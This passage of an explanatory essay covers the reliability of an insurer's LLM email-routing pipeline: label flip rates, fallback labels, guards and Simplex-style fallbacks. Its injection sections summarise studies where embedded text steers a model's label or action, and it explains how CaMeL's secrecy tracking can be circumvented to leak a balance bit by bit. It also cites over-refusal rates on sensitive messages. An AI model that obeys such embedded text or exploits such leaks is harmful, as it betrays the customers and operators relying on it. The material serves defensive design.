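The insurer might also count labels to find out, for instance, whether injury claims are more common among a particular broker's customers. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied such comparisons in social science in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 labelling tasks from published research, such as identifying the political leaning of a sentence, and had 18 models do each task with five to seven prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with the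 models' labels and once with human labels.

Their measure of risk averages two error rates: how often the models' labels showed a significant difference where the human labels did not, and how often they missed or reversed a difference that the human labels showed. For GPT-4o, these rates were 26% and 36%, so the risk was 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, barely better than the 53% for random labels. On one task, a model had a risk of 50% despite scoring 0.93 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. A few errors can create a false difference between two groups if they are more common in one group than in the other.

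Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. These percentages reflect the choice of model as well as the prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of wording.

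Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical model explained. They compared styles of prompt, with or without examples and brief or detailed. Their finding is consistent with the flip rates because two prompts in the same style can be equally reliable on average and still disagree about many texts.

The comparison counts a conclusion as wrong whenever the two sets of labels give results on different sides of the usual significance threshold, so a few labels can decide whether a result near the threshold counts as wrong. But errors were also common far from the threshold. Using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% for human and model labels mixed without a statistical correction. For the question about the broker, the insurer might therefore do better to have a claims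 handler label 100 emails than to count the pipeline's labels on 100,000.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep the labels in a fixed order. Clef's software sorts the options before the model sees them, which accounts for part of its low flip rate. Sorting prevents accidental changes, such as when a new version of a software library lists an enum in a different order. It doesn't remove the model's preference for certain positions. The email about the neck pain would always get the same label, but possibly still because "motor" comes first.

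Contextual calibration takes almost no extra compute, but the operator needs access to the label probabilities, which some providers don't supply. It has also worked less well on newer models. When Wang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by 2.9 points and the flip rate rose by 3.3. PriDe, the correction proposed in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, raised accuracy by 0.9 points and left the flip rate about the same.

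Calibration assumes that an empty input should favour no label, but in the insurer's label set the right label for an empty email is other. Suppose the model is given "N/A" as the email and assigns a probability of 0.90 to other and 0.025 to each remaining label. Dividing by these numbers lowers the score for other by a factor of 36 relative to each remaining label, which would push emails that aren't claims into motor, home, travel or injury.

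Averaging over label orders uses more computation. In cyclic averaging, the software rotates the list so that each label takes every position once, then averages the logarithms of each label's probabilities:

```
score of a label = [log p(label | rotation 1) + ... + log p(label | rotation K)] / K
```

With five labels, this averaging takes five requests per email. When Huang and colleagues applied the method to the 20 bank categories, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 78.0% and its flip rate fell from 17.0% to 10.3%. Some dependence on label order remains because the average includes only five of the 120 possible orders of five labels, and the starting order determines which five.

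Huang and colleagues' method, Runoff, removes the dependence on label order. The model first judges each label separately. The software then keeps at least three of the leading labels and averages over rotations of those. The original order never enters the calculation, so Qwen3-8B changed no answers after shuffling. Its accuracy was 76.7%. Runoff was three to four times as fast as cyclic averaging with 20 labels, but about the same speed with four or five, so the insurer would save little time.

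If the provider returns only the label, the insurer can use several prompts and take a majority vote. Hanna and Feng voted over all rotations and asked for reasoning each time. This gave the highest accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, but it took four requests with reasoning per question. The insurer could also send an email to a claims handler whenever the prompts produce different labels.

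Only some emails need several requests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a decision model's probability was a good guide to which labels would change with the prompt's format. They repeated the request in four other formats only for the quarter of rows where the model was least confident. This doubled the number of requests instead of multiplying it by five, and achieved 79–89% of the decision models' accuracy gain from repeating every row. An ordinary language model's stated confidence was much less informative.

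Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the task. Clef and Kev-27B, both fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B, changed far fewer labels than the original when the options were renamed or reordered, but about as many as the original when the table had a different layout. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), a model trained on medical questions lost only about one point of accuracy when the wrong options were shuffled, but the change in accuracy is a poor measure of how many individual answers changed. To fine-tune, the insurer would need labelled emails and a training run, and it would then have to measure errors again for the new configuration.

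### Measuring the flip rate

The insurer can measure the flip rate on old emails before anyone has determined their correct labels.

1. Draw a random sample of emails that meet the claim's conditions, and fix the rest of the configuration.
2. Write the altered prompts before looking at any results. They may reorder the labels, reword the instructions or change the separators, but a claims handler should confirm that they still ask for the same thing. A new definition of "injury" would be a different task.
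3. Run the current prompt twice to measure the background noise, then run each altered prompt once.
4. For each altered prompt, count the emails whose label differs from the label in the first run. Count an invalid output as a difference.
5. Count the emails whose label changed under at least one altered prompt.

For n emails, the calculation is:

```
flip rate = (number of emails whose label changed) / n
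```

Suppose the insurer does this with 400 emails and gets these invented results:

| Change to the prompt | Labels changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 4 | 1.0% |
| Label order reversed | 24 | 6.0% |
| Instructions reworded | 14 | 3.5% |
| Commas between labels replaced by line breaks | 8 | 2.0% |
| At least one of the three changes | 34 | 8.5% |

Reversing the order changes six times as many labels as rerunning the same prompt, so the model is clearly sensitive to order. When the two prompts give an email different labels, at most one label can be right. Since they disagree on 6% of emails, their error rates must add up to at least 6%, and at least one of them must be 3% or more. The insurer wanted to claim at most 2 errors in 100 emails, but at least one of these two equally reasonable prompts fails to meet that bound, and the insurer can't tell which from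 the flip rate alone.

To find out, a claims handler marks all 400 emails. The original prompt was right on 372 of them, or 93.0%. Among the 24 emails whose labels changed when the order was reversed, the original label was right in 11 cases, the new one in 10 and neither in 3. The reversed prompt was therefore right on 371 emails, or 92.8%. The two prompts are almost equally accurate, but each mislabels some customers' emails that the other labels correctly. The 93.0% figure applies only to the original prompt, so if the insurer rewords its instructions, it has to measure accuracy again, however minor the edit seems.

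Even with a low flip rate, the labels could have been wrong. Of the 366 emails that kept the same label under all three changes, the handler finds 14 with the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found many more such errors in harder tasks, where between 17% and 23% of the decision models' row classifications and anomaly decisions were wrong but did not change when the table was rewritten. The models' confidence was almost as high for these stable errors as for stable correct answers. The insurer's model could, for example, label every report of a stolen caravan as travel under every prompt, when the handlers would label it as home.

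## Does a closed input format keep unexpected inputs out?

The insurer can use old emails to measure how often the pipeline goes wrong on the mail it already receives, but a customer may later send something very different. The insurer could replace the email address with a web form, but whether that keeps unexpected inputs out depends on the fields. Some forms allow only a limited number of possible inputs, while others just divide free text into fields.

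### A form with 21,600 possible inputs

Suppose the form has five drop-down menus, offering 5 insurance products, 27 countries where the loss could have happened, 4 sales channels, 4 bands for the number of earlier claims and 10 bands for the amount. The model reads the selections and picks either open_file or route_to_human. The form accepts exactly 5 × 27 × 4 × 4 × 10 = 21,600 different inputs.

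The insurer can run the model on every input the form accepts and have a claims handler check each answer against the written procedure. At 30 seconds per answer, this takes 180 hours, or about five weeks of work. Once the handler has corrected the mistakes, the insurer can make the strongest possible claim, that every accepted input leads to the prescribed action. It doesn't have to estimate an error rate or show that the test cases were typical.

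The competence claim holds only as long as the answers stay the same, and a model may answer the same input differently next time. The insurer can avoid this by storing the 21,600 checked answers in a table and looking them up, but then the model is used only to draft the table, not to handle insurance claims. If the procedure is precise enough to determine the answer for every combination, a short program could also have produced the table.

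A finite format also doesn't ensure that the selections are correct. A customer whose caravan was stolen may choose the wrong product, and the table will return the action for that product.

Some finite forms allow too many inputs to check. If the form also asks for the date of the incident and accepts any day in the past year, the number of possible inputs rises to 7,884,000. Checking them by hand would take 65,700 hours.

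### Adding one free-text field

If the insurer adds a 200-character box labelled "What happened?", a customer could enter about 10^286 different texts using only 26 letters and the space. The form still looks structured, and the model may receive it as a JSON record, but that box can contain text in Polish, a description of a second accident or a complaint about last year's claim.

The free-text box is also the reason to use a language model. A menu won't have an option for a neighbour's tree falling on the car while he was cutting it down, and a lookup table can't interpret a written description of the accident.

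The closed fields are still useful because ordinary code can copy a date or policy number from them into the record. The competence claim then covers fewer of the model's decisions, but it still has to cover any input that arrives in the free-text box.

### Inputs that fit no label

Some messages fit none of the permitted labels. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) defines open-set text classification as assigning a text to a known class or rejecting it as unknown, and notes that many systems still assume every text belongs to a known class. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) describes CLINC150, a standard benchmark for conversational systems, as having 150 categories of request, plus 1,000 test requests that belong to none of them.

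A model with masked outputs can reject a text only if the label set includes a label for rejection. Tang and Zheng explain in *Typed Decision Models* (2026) that decision models such as Jev have the same limitation, even when their input is free text.

In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three decision models on lists with no correct option. The models had to choose software tools for a request, passages that answered a question, or articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that were violated in a case. Jev and Liquid d1 chose an option every time. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused 46% of the lists of random options, without giving a reason, but far fewer of the other lists.

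When the models did answer, their mean confidence (the probability of the chosen option) was between 0.49 and 0.87. It was highest on the legal cases, at 0.83 to 0.87, although every answer there was wrong. On cases with exactly one violated article, the same models' confidence had differed from their accuracy by an average of 1 to 3 percentage points. An insurer that tested confidence only on emails with a correct label would not detect this overconfidence.

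Munot then added "none of the above" to the lists. The models chose it for 93% to 100% of the lists of random tools or passages, 79% to 88% of the lists containing only a question's own wrong passages, and only 7% to 37% of the legal cases. An advertisement for office furniture resembles the random lists, so the insurer's model would probably label it "other". An email from a customer asking why her car premium has risen is harder, because it shares much of its vocabulary with a motor claim.

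A fallback label can also attract too many inputs. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social-media comments and told them to answer Other, Neutral or No in unclear cases. The models marked 1.85% of the comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a reference based on human judgement, and the paper reports that they missed 79% of hateful comments. The models agreed with one another mostly on the fallback labels, so their agreement was poor evidence of accuracy.

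The insurer should therefore define "other" by what the email contains, for instance "does not report a loss", and use a separate value for uncertainty. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes treating only some of the topics in a topic dataset as known, and the insurer can test "other" the same way. If it removes "travel" from the list, emails about lost luggage should go to "other", and the test would show how many go to "home" instead.

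Even a perfect "other" label would miss many emails outside the claim's conditions, because they fit one of the remaining labels well. A lawyer's letter about a car crash belongs under "motor", and so does a report of two crashes. The pipeline has to check the conditions separately from the label.

### Instructions embedded in the input

The person filling in the box can also write text intended to change the model's answer, which is known as prompt injection. This is possible because the model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's words together. A closed label set only prevents answers outside the set, and an attacker usually wants one of the allowed answers.

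In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added such text to 200 news articles that five systems had to sort into four topics. For each article, they picked a wrong topic at random and tried five kinds of text in favour of it, in three positions. Among articles that a system had not already assigned to that topic, the added text moved between 15% and 54% of answers to it, depending on the system. An instruction to disregard instructions in the input might have lowered these rates, but none of the prompts included one.

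*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) reports a much lower rate. Jev had to choose a software agent's next action after reading a tool's output that contained a malicious request. It chose the attacker's action in 9 of 510 cases (1.8%). Trying 24 reworded versions of each request raised this to 3.5%. Wu and Lim conclude that closed outputs "change but do not eliminate" the risk. Jev was most resistant when it had clearly preferred a safe action and the malicious request was only part of a longer text, with 1 of 468 attacks succeeding. The insurer can't rely on this protection, because the customer writes the whole email.

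The kind of text probably also explains some of the difference. In Wu and Lim's tests, adding a command to ignore earlier instructions weakened the attacks. One of Yao and colleagues' texts instead claimed that someone had already verified the article's topic, which looks like information about the task. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, found a similar pattern when five models converted industrial documents, such as safety data sheets, into records with a prescribed schema. Attempts to override the instructions succeeded in 30% of trials with GPT-4o and 0% with a Claude Sonnet model (the paper is inconsistent about which version). Attempts to insert false data succeeded in 100% of trials with GPT-4o and 45% with the Sonnet model.

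In Watson and colleagues' trials, text hidden in the source document succeeded 57.0% of the time across all models and attacks. The documents were synthetic, and a program judged success by searching for telltale words. Still, false data would plausibly be hard for a model to reject, because customers do write things like "sorry, the garage now says 1,350 pounds", and the model ought to accept a genuine correction.

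A model that gives stable answers when the wording changes may still be easy to manipulate. *DecisionRobust* (2026) compared 30 decision models, using attacks selected by testing them on six of those models. The model least affected by rewording made errors on 11.4% of reworded inputs, but gave the attacker's answer on 55.3% of inputs with embedded instructions.

### Defences against embedded instructions

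The insurer might send an email to a claims handler whenever the model's confidence is low. Yao and colleagues tested this kind of check with a threshold designed to flag at most 5% of unaltered articles. On four of the five systems, confidence was lower for a manipulated answer than for an unaltered one 86% to 90% of the time. But most unaltered answers had a probability close to 1, and the least confident few determined the threshold, which was between 0.62 and 0.70 on the three systems available through a provider. In one example, the added text changed a sports article's label from sports at 1.00 to world news at 0.80, and the answer still passed the check.

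When a simple note was added, the check missed 51% to 70% of the manipulated answers on those three systems, though the margins of error are wide. When the note also included a claim that its label was certain, the note changed 99% to 100% of the answers, and the check missed nearly all of them.

Asking a second model or rephrasing the question did not help either. Given the same altered article, the second model chose the attacker's topic in 99% to 100% of these cases, and the rephrased question produced it every time. Majority voting can correct random errors, but the embedded text pushes every vote toward the same topic.

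Another defence is to rename the labels, so that an instruction to answer "positive" no longer names a permitted answer. Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, tried this on 200 film reviews with nine model configurations. Replacement labels with a related meaning, such as "good" and "bad", gave higher accuracy under attack than the original labels in only three of the nine configurations.

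Wu and Lim also describe StruQ, which combines a structured input format with training that teaches the model to separate instructions from data. The training is essential because without it, a field name such as customer_text is just more tokens in the prompt. Since none of these defences is complete, the insurer also has to limit what a wrong label can trigger.

### Sensitive content

Customers sometimes have to email the insurer about an assault or a racist attack on their home. A model may refuse to sort such an email because of its subject, even though the task is harmless. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) calls this over-refusal. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models were asked to rewrite hateful messages to remove the hate. They refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, and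 most often on the dataset with the most names of social groups. Labeling an email doesn't require writing new text on the subject, so the insurer can probably expect fewer refusals than in that study.

An insurer that runs its own decoding engine may never see a refusal, because the mask can block the refusal's first word and force the model to output a label, as it did with the change of address.

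Sensitive content might also shift the label without any refusal. Pramanik and colleagues' results on hateful comments could be an example, but the models also missed 75% of sarcastic comments, so the rule for unclear cases and the subtlety of the language seem more likely explanations than sensitivity. The insurer can check for this effect in its own mail by comparing the error rate on emails that describe violence with the rate on other emails about injuries.

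### Which conditions can software check?

A robotaxi can compare its position with a map, but deciding whether faded lane lines are still visible enough takes more judgement. The insurer's conditions also differ in how much judgement they require. Code can easily measure the length of a message, but counting the incidents in it requires understanding the text.

| Condition | How to check it | What the check can miss |
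|---|---|---|
| Length is within the tested range | Code counts characters or tokens | Nothing |
| Sender is a policyholder | Code compares the address with customer records | A forged address |
| Message is in English | A language-identification program | Very short or mixed-language messages |
| Facts are in the body, not an attachment | Code detects attachments and their file types; a model or person reads the body | A body that leaves out one fact |
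| Message concerns a single incident | A model or person reads it | A second accident mentioned in passing |

Some checks must run before the software prepares the prompt. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that a PDF's layout, fonts and rendering may show why a passage is suspect, but the model receives only the extracted text. Code that searches for white text on a white background must therefore examine the original file.

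Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails fall outside the conditions, and the checks, one of which uses a second language model, catch 90 of them. The other 10 continue through the pipeline, and the competence claim does not cover how often they are handled correctly.

The second model receives the same text as the first, so embedded text may mislead both. A person who wants a claim paid can rewrite an email until it passes, whereas snow can make a vehicle's sensors fail but does not change in response to them.

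### Mapping failures with AutoODD

The insurer may have overlooked some conditions. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) describes a search for conditions under which a vision model fails, without access to the model's internals. A person first lists categories, such as weather and time of day, and the options in each. A language model then chooses one option per category, software produces a matching image, and the system records whether the vision model handles it correctly. After each test, statistical models called Gaussian processes update their estimates of where failures are likely and how uncertain those estimates are. At a set fraction of the steps, the estimates override the language model's choice.

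In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise ten digits in ten colours but left out one digit, one colour or ten random combinations. AutoODD's search for failures worked better when the failures followed a pattern, such as every cyan digit, than when they were random. The researchers then tested AirTrack, which detects other aircraft in camera images. Three times of day, four levels of cloud, six backgrounds, four seasons and five kinds of weather gave 1,440 possible combinations. AutoODD found failures faster than a version that chose some of its tests at random. GPT-4o generated the scenes, so some failures might come from the artificial images.

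Each of the 21,600 combinations on the insurer's form is a complete input, but a combination such as "twilight, fog, tall mountains" describes any number of images. A single failure shows that the model can fail in those conditions, but success on one image is weak evidence about the next.

To apply the method to emails, someone would have to think of the categories. Martin and colleagues leave searching without a fixed list of categories to future work. The insurer could begin with three ranges of length, one or two incidents, a stated or missing date, and four types of sender, which make 48 combinations. With 20 emails for each, a handler would have 960 to check. If most failures involved long emails from brokers, the insurer could exclude such emails from the conditions of its competence claim, and ordinary code could recognise them by their length and sender.

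## What does a fixed list of actions guarantee?

Some emails outside the claim's conditions will get past the insurer's checks, and some customers will write text meant to steer the model. The insurer can still limit the harm by restricting what the pipeline can do. The model can choose only open_file, request_document, route_to_human or close_duplicate, so it can't pay anyone, change a policy or delete a record.

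### Staying on the list and choosing from it

The insurer might claim that the pipeline never does anything off the list, and also that it picks the right item for each email. These claims need different support.

Software can enforce the first. Conventional code reads the action in the model's record and runs the matching routine:

```
if action is "open_file":              create a claim file
else if action is "request_document":  send the standard letter
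else if action is "close_duplicate":   close the email as a repeat
else:                                  put the email in a handler's queue
```

None of the routines makes a payment, so no output can cause one. Like schema-validity, this guarantee would hold for a model with random weights. It doesn't need constrained decoding, because a misspelt or invented action goes to the handler's queue. But it holds only if the model has no other way to act. If the model could also run database commands, the list would restrict only one of the ways it can affect the insurer's systems.

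If a customer reports her damaged car for the first time and the model picks close_duplicate, the code finds the name on the list and closes the email. The pipeline has taken only a listed action, but a genuine claim has been lost. Only evidence about the model's choices can show that such errors are rare. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that propose changes to cloud servers. A gate enforces the approval procedure, while assurance that a change makes sense remains "probabilistic and calibration-dependent".

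### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long had to use components they could not verify. In a 2001 paper, Lui Sha described one safe way to do this, the Simplex architecture, which switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, writes that the system keeps the safety of the first controller while gaining the features of the second.

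Sha (2008) illustrates the idea with two sorting programs in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. One is slow but formally verified, and the other is fast but too complex to verify. A small verified component allows the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one does the sorting. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and would be correct if a human replaced the fast program.

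In a control system, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the system would remain within its stability margin after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one, based on control laws that had been used on the 747 for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

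In the insurer's pipeline, the model is the complex component, a guard decides whether to accept its choice, and route_to_human is the simple fallback. Code can quickly check that a list is sorted, but not that an email repeats an earlier claim. The guard therefore has to work like one in a control system, by checking whether a claims handler could still correct the action if it were wrong. Opening an unnecessary file passes this test because a handler can close it, but closing a genuine claim passes only if someone notices the mistake.

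Sha requires engineers to verify that the complex component can't corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs in time, and that it works despite every fault they have assumed. The insurer could easily overlook the second requirement. If a new model version sends ten times as many emails to the handlers, every transfer is permitted, but urgent claims may wait for weeks.

The guard also depends on facts about the rest of the system. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that Simplex may fail when physical damage changes the dynamics it was designed for. Something similar would happen if the insurer began paying small claims automatically as soon as a file opened. The model and the guard would be unchanged, but open_file would no longer be harmless.

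Researchers now apply Simplex to language models. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, the models make proposals, a rules engine decides, and validated conventional programs form the verified tier. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) cautions that language models fail through deviations in probabilistic reasoning, not hardware faults or explicit logic errors, and says that how to adapt the older methods is an open question. This difference matters more when the guard has to recognise a bad judgement than when it enforces a rule such as "no payment without a handler", which works whatever caused the request.

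### The case for trusting guards

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes a general case for this approach. It uses "assurance" to mean a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound, such as once in a million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't support such a claim when the required confidence is very high, so engineers also need to understand thoroughly how the critical components work. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, because a model learns its behaviour from examples and its internal operation is opaque. They therefore argue that the safety of the whole system should depend as little as possible on the model and as much as possible on simpler components that guard it.

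Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, which seeks assurance for the model itself through careful training, internal guardrails and examination. A system can combine the two. The dependability perspective isn't specific to AI, since engineers used similar methods to include commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

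People use the word "guardrail" both for training that makes a model refuse and for code that blocks an action, which obscures this choice. University of York's *New white paper* (2024) suggests that the concept may be too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific controls. It helps to distinguish controls on a model's internals from controls on its visible behaviour. Further training is an internal control, and the insurer can learn its effect only by measuring what the model does afterwards. A rule that blocks payments above 500 pounds controls visible behaviour, and a programmer can verify it by reading a few lines of code.

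The argument for guards is strongest when software can detect the harm they should prevent. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that tolerating faults depends on well-defined safety requirements. A payment limit is one such requirement, but "never close a genuine new claim" is harder to enforce because whether a claim is new depends on what two emails mean.

### Six designs for agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the assumption that embedded instructions will sometimes succeed. Their guiding principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns:

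| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result | The choice of action, if the text is in the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | The arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | The value for that document |
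| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside data but has no tools | The content of the values that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the outside data | The content of the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the removal |

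The action-selector is closest to the insurer's pipeline. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare it to a switch statement, which runs one of several prepared routines in a program. They describe it as immune to prompt injection because the model never sees what an action returns. But the insurer's model has to read the customer's email to choose an action, so the email is both the request and the untrusted text. Their example is a shop's chatbot that can retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. An attacker would gain little by triggering either action. The chatbot is protected because the actions on its list are harmless, but the insurer's list includes close_duplicate, which can do harm.

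Fixing a plan in advance wouldn't help the insurer choose an action, because the right action depends on the email. The map-reduce pattern is more useful because it sends each email to a separate model call, so text in one customer's email can't change another customer's record. The insurer would lose this protection if it put 50 emails into one prompt to save money.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. A privileged model sees only this request and writes a program that reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and sends the email. The quarantined model can't use tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks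 a security policy before each tool call.

If a calendar entry contains an instruction to forward the user's contracts to a stranger, the program has no step that forwards them. The policy can block the call if untrusted text changes a recipient's address. But the quarantined model may still write a false schedule, which the boss would receive.

AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, gives agents tools in a simulated environment and uses conventional code to check the resulting state. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The average drop is modest, but it can be much larger for some tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed.

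Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the protection. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it based on secret data. An attacker's program can start with a variable called "rich" set to true and change it to false only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never touches the variable, so it stays true without a secrecy mark. A later step can send an email whenever "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. In another attack, whether CaMeL blocks a call reveals one bit of the secret, and an ordinary retry loop outside the interpreter lets the attacker collect more bits.

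Their alternative tracks every value in a small programming language, with computer-checked proofs. On the banking tasks, an agent built this way completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. So even a proven interpreter doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail in practice.

FIDES, a related system, has an option to let values such as booleans and enums pass a policy because their possible influence is small, although its developers left the option off in their evaluation. A choice among the insurer's four actions carries at most two bits of information, which is too little for an attacker to hide a customer's address in but enough to close a claim.

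### Free-text arguments

The insurer's request_document action sends a standard letter. If the list instead contained send_email, with a body written by the model, the pipeline could send an email that admits liability, promises a payment or quotes another customer's medical details, while using only permitted actions. Permitting an action with a free-text argument therefore permits an enormous number of different actions.

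The insurer can keep most of the convenience by letting the model choose from, say, 12 document types and having code insert the choice into the letter. A lawyer can then read all 12 letters before the system launches. The code should take the postal address from the customer's file, because the model might copy a false address from the email.

Guards that check arguments can be effective against attacks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that a guard enforcing rules on tool calls cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in an AgentDojo evaluation using GPT-4o. Task completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without attacks but rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. However, someone has to write suitable rules for each use. The guard in *Bounded Agents* (2026) needed a separate classification of actions, and separate restrictions on combining them, for each of AgentDojo's domains.

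### A guard for close_duplicate

An email can repeat an earlier claim only if the customer already has one on file. The insurer's guard can therefore allow close_duplicate only when the sender's address belongs to a customer with an open claim file, and send all other proposed closures to a handler.

Suppose 800 of every 1,000 emails report a new claim, and 30 of those 800 come from customers who already have an open file. A model that always chose close_duplicate would close all 800 new claims without the guard, but could close only those 30 with it.

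The insurer wants no more than 1 genuine claim closed as a duplicate per 1,000 emails. To meet this target without the guard, the model can wrongly close at most 1 of the 800 new claims, an error rate of 0.125%. With the guard, only 30 of those claims remain exposed, so the model can wrongly close 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. The guard makes the target much easier to meet without making the model more accurate. The figure of 30 comes from the insurer's records and can change if customers start to claim more often.

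Requiring the same policy number and incident date as well would probably catch some mistakes. But the insurer can't count on this in the worst case, because a guard can limit a model only with information that the model doesn't control. Here the model supplies both values, so a model that misreads the date could create the match that the guard checks for.

### Sequences of actions

The insurer's pipeline picks one action per email, but many agents choose an action, see the result and choose again. With four actions, 20 steps allow about 1.1 trillion sequences (4^20). Nobody can test them all, and approving each action separately doesn't make every sequence safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant limited to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Embedded text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

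A guard can track the state of each claim instead of counting sequences of actions. Suppose a claim can have no file, an open file, a document outstanding, a handler assigned, or a closed file. Five states and four actions make 20 combinations, and the insurer can decide whether to permit each one. If the starting state is acceptable, and every action permitted in an acceptable state leads to an acceptable state, no sequence of permitted actions of any length can reach an unacceptable state. Constrained decoding uses the same reasoning to keep a valid ending possible.

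The recorded state has to include everything that matters, because the guard can't detect a harm that depends on something the software doesn't record. For example, the five states don't show how many letters a customer has received, so the guard might permit a 20th request for the same receipt. Adding a count from zero to three gives 80 combinations, which is still easy to review.

### Permitted actions at the wrong time

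An action can be right at one moment and harmful a minute later. Suppose the guard confirms at 10:00 that the customer has an open claim. At 10:01 a handler closes that claim because the customer seems to have withdrawn it, and at 10:02 the pipeline closes her new email as a repeat. She now has no open claim. The insurer can prevent this by having the database check the file and close the email as a single operation.

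Other timing problems aren't visible in the database. A standard letter asking a widow for her husband's driving licence may be permitted in every recorded state, yet be cruel two days after he died in an accident. The guard would need to interpret the email to stop the letter.

### Guards that have to interpret the input

Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this difficulty in driving. A guard for a self-driving car requires the positions of other vehicles, and detecting them usually takes machine learning. They propose adding a simpler or different guard to each guard that uses machine learning, until the last layer is conventional software. They also suggest using diverse components and restricting each perception component to a very narrow operational design domain (ODD). *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends Simplex to perception, so that learned components and safety components can cooperate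 in that task.

The insurer could use a second model to compare a suspected duplicate with the earlier claim. This might catch many ordinary mistakes, but in Yao and colleagues' tests, text that misled one model and escaped the confidence check almost always misled a second. Adding a different model is therefore no substitute for a component that is simple enough to trust. Sha reached a similar conclusion about software in general in a 2001 paper. According to Foo's summary in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued that reliability depends on a simple, reliable core and not on the degree of diversity.

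### Does every agent need three layers?

In their position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single guard can make an agent safe. The timing of checks is central to their argument. Their example is a care-home robot told to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. One layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. A second checks the actual situation, for instance that a room isn't closed for a clinical procedure. The third controls the robot's movement, such as the force of its arm.

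Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, it provides its guarantee with a certain probability. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption, so the probabilities multiply. With the paper's illustrative figures:

```
P(safe) = P(plan is acceptable)
          × P(situation is acceptable, given the plan)
          × P(movement is safe, given both)
        = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96
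        = 0.857
```

This would leave about one run in seven unsafe. The calculation still shows that three fairly reliable layers can make an unreliable system.

The argument is right that nobody can confirm before the robot sets off that a corridor will be clear when it arrives, just as the insurer's guard can't rely at 10:02 on a check it made at 10:00. But Bensalem and colleagues also claim that any adequate design must have at least three independently certified stages. They derive this from three requirements that each assign one kind of safety to its own stage, so the premises already contain most of the conclusion. They would also count a single program that made every check at the right time as three layers with hidden boundaries, which makes their claim almost impossible to refute. Separate layers may well be easier to audit, which is a reason to prefer them but doesn't prove that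 they are necessary.

The third layer also assumes a physical machine in continuous motion. The insurer's pipeline has no such control loop, so the argument would support at most two stages for it, one checking the proposed action and one checking the claim file at the moment of execution.

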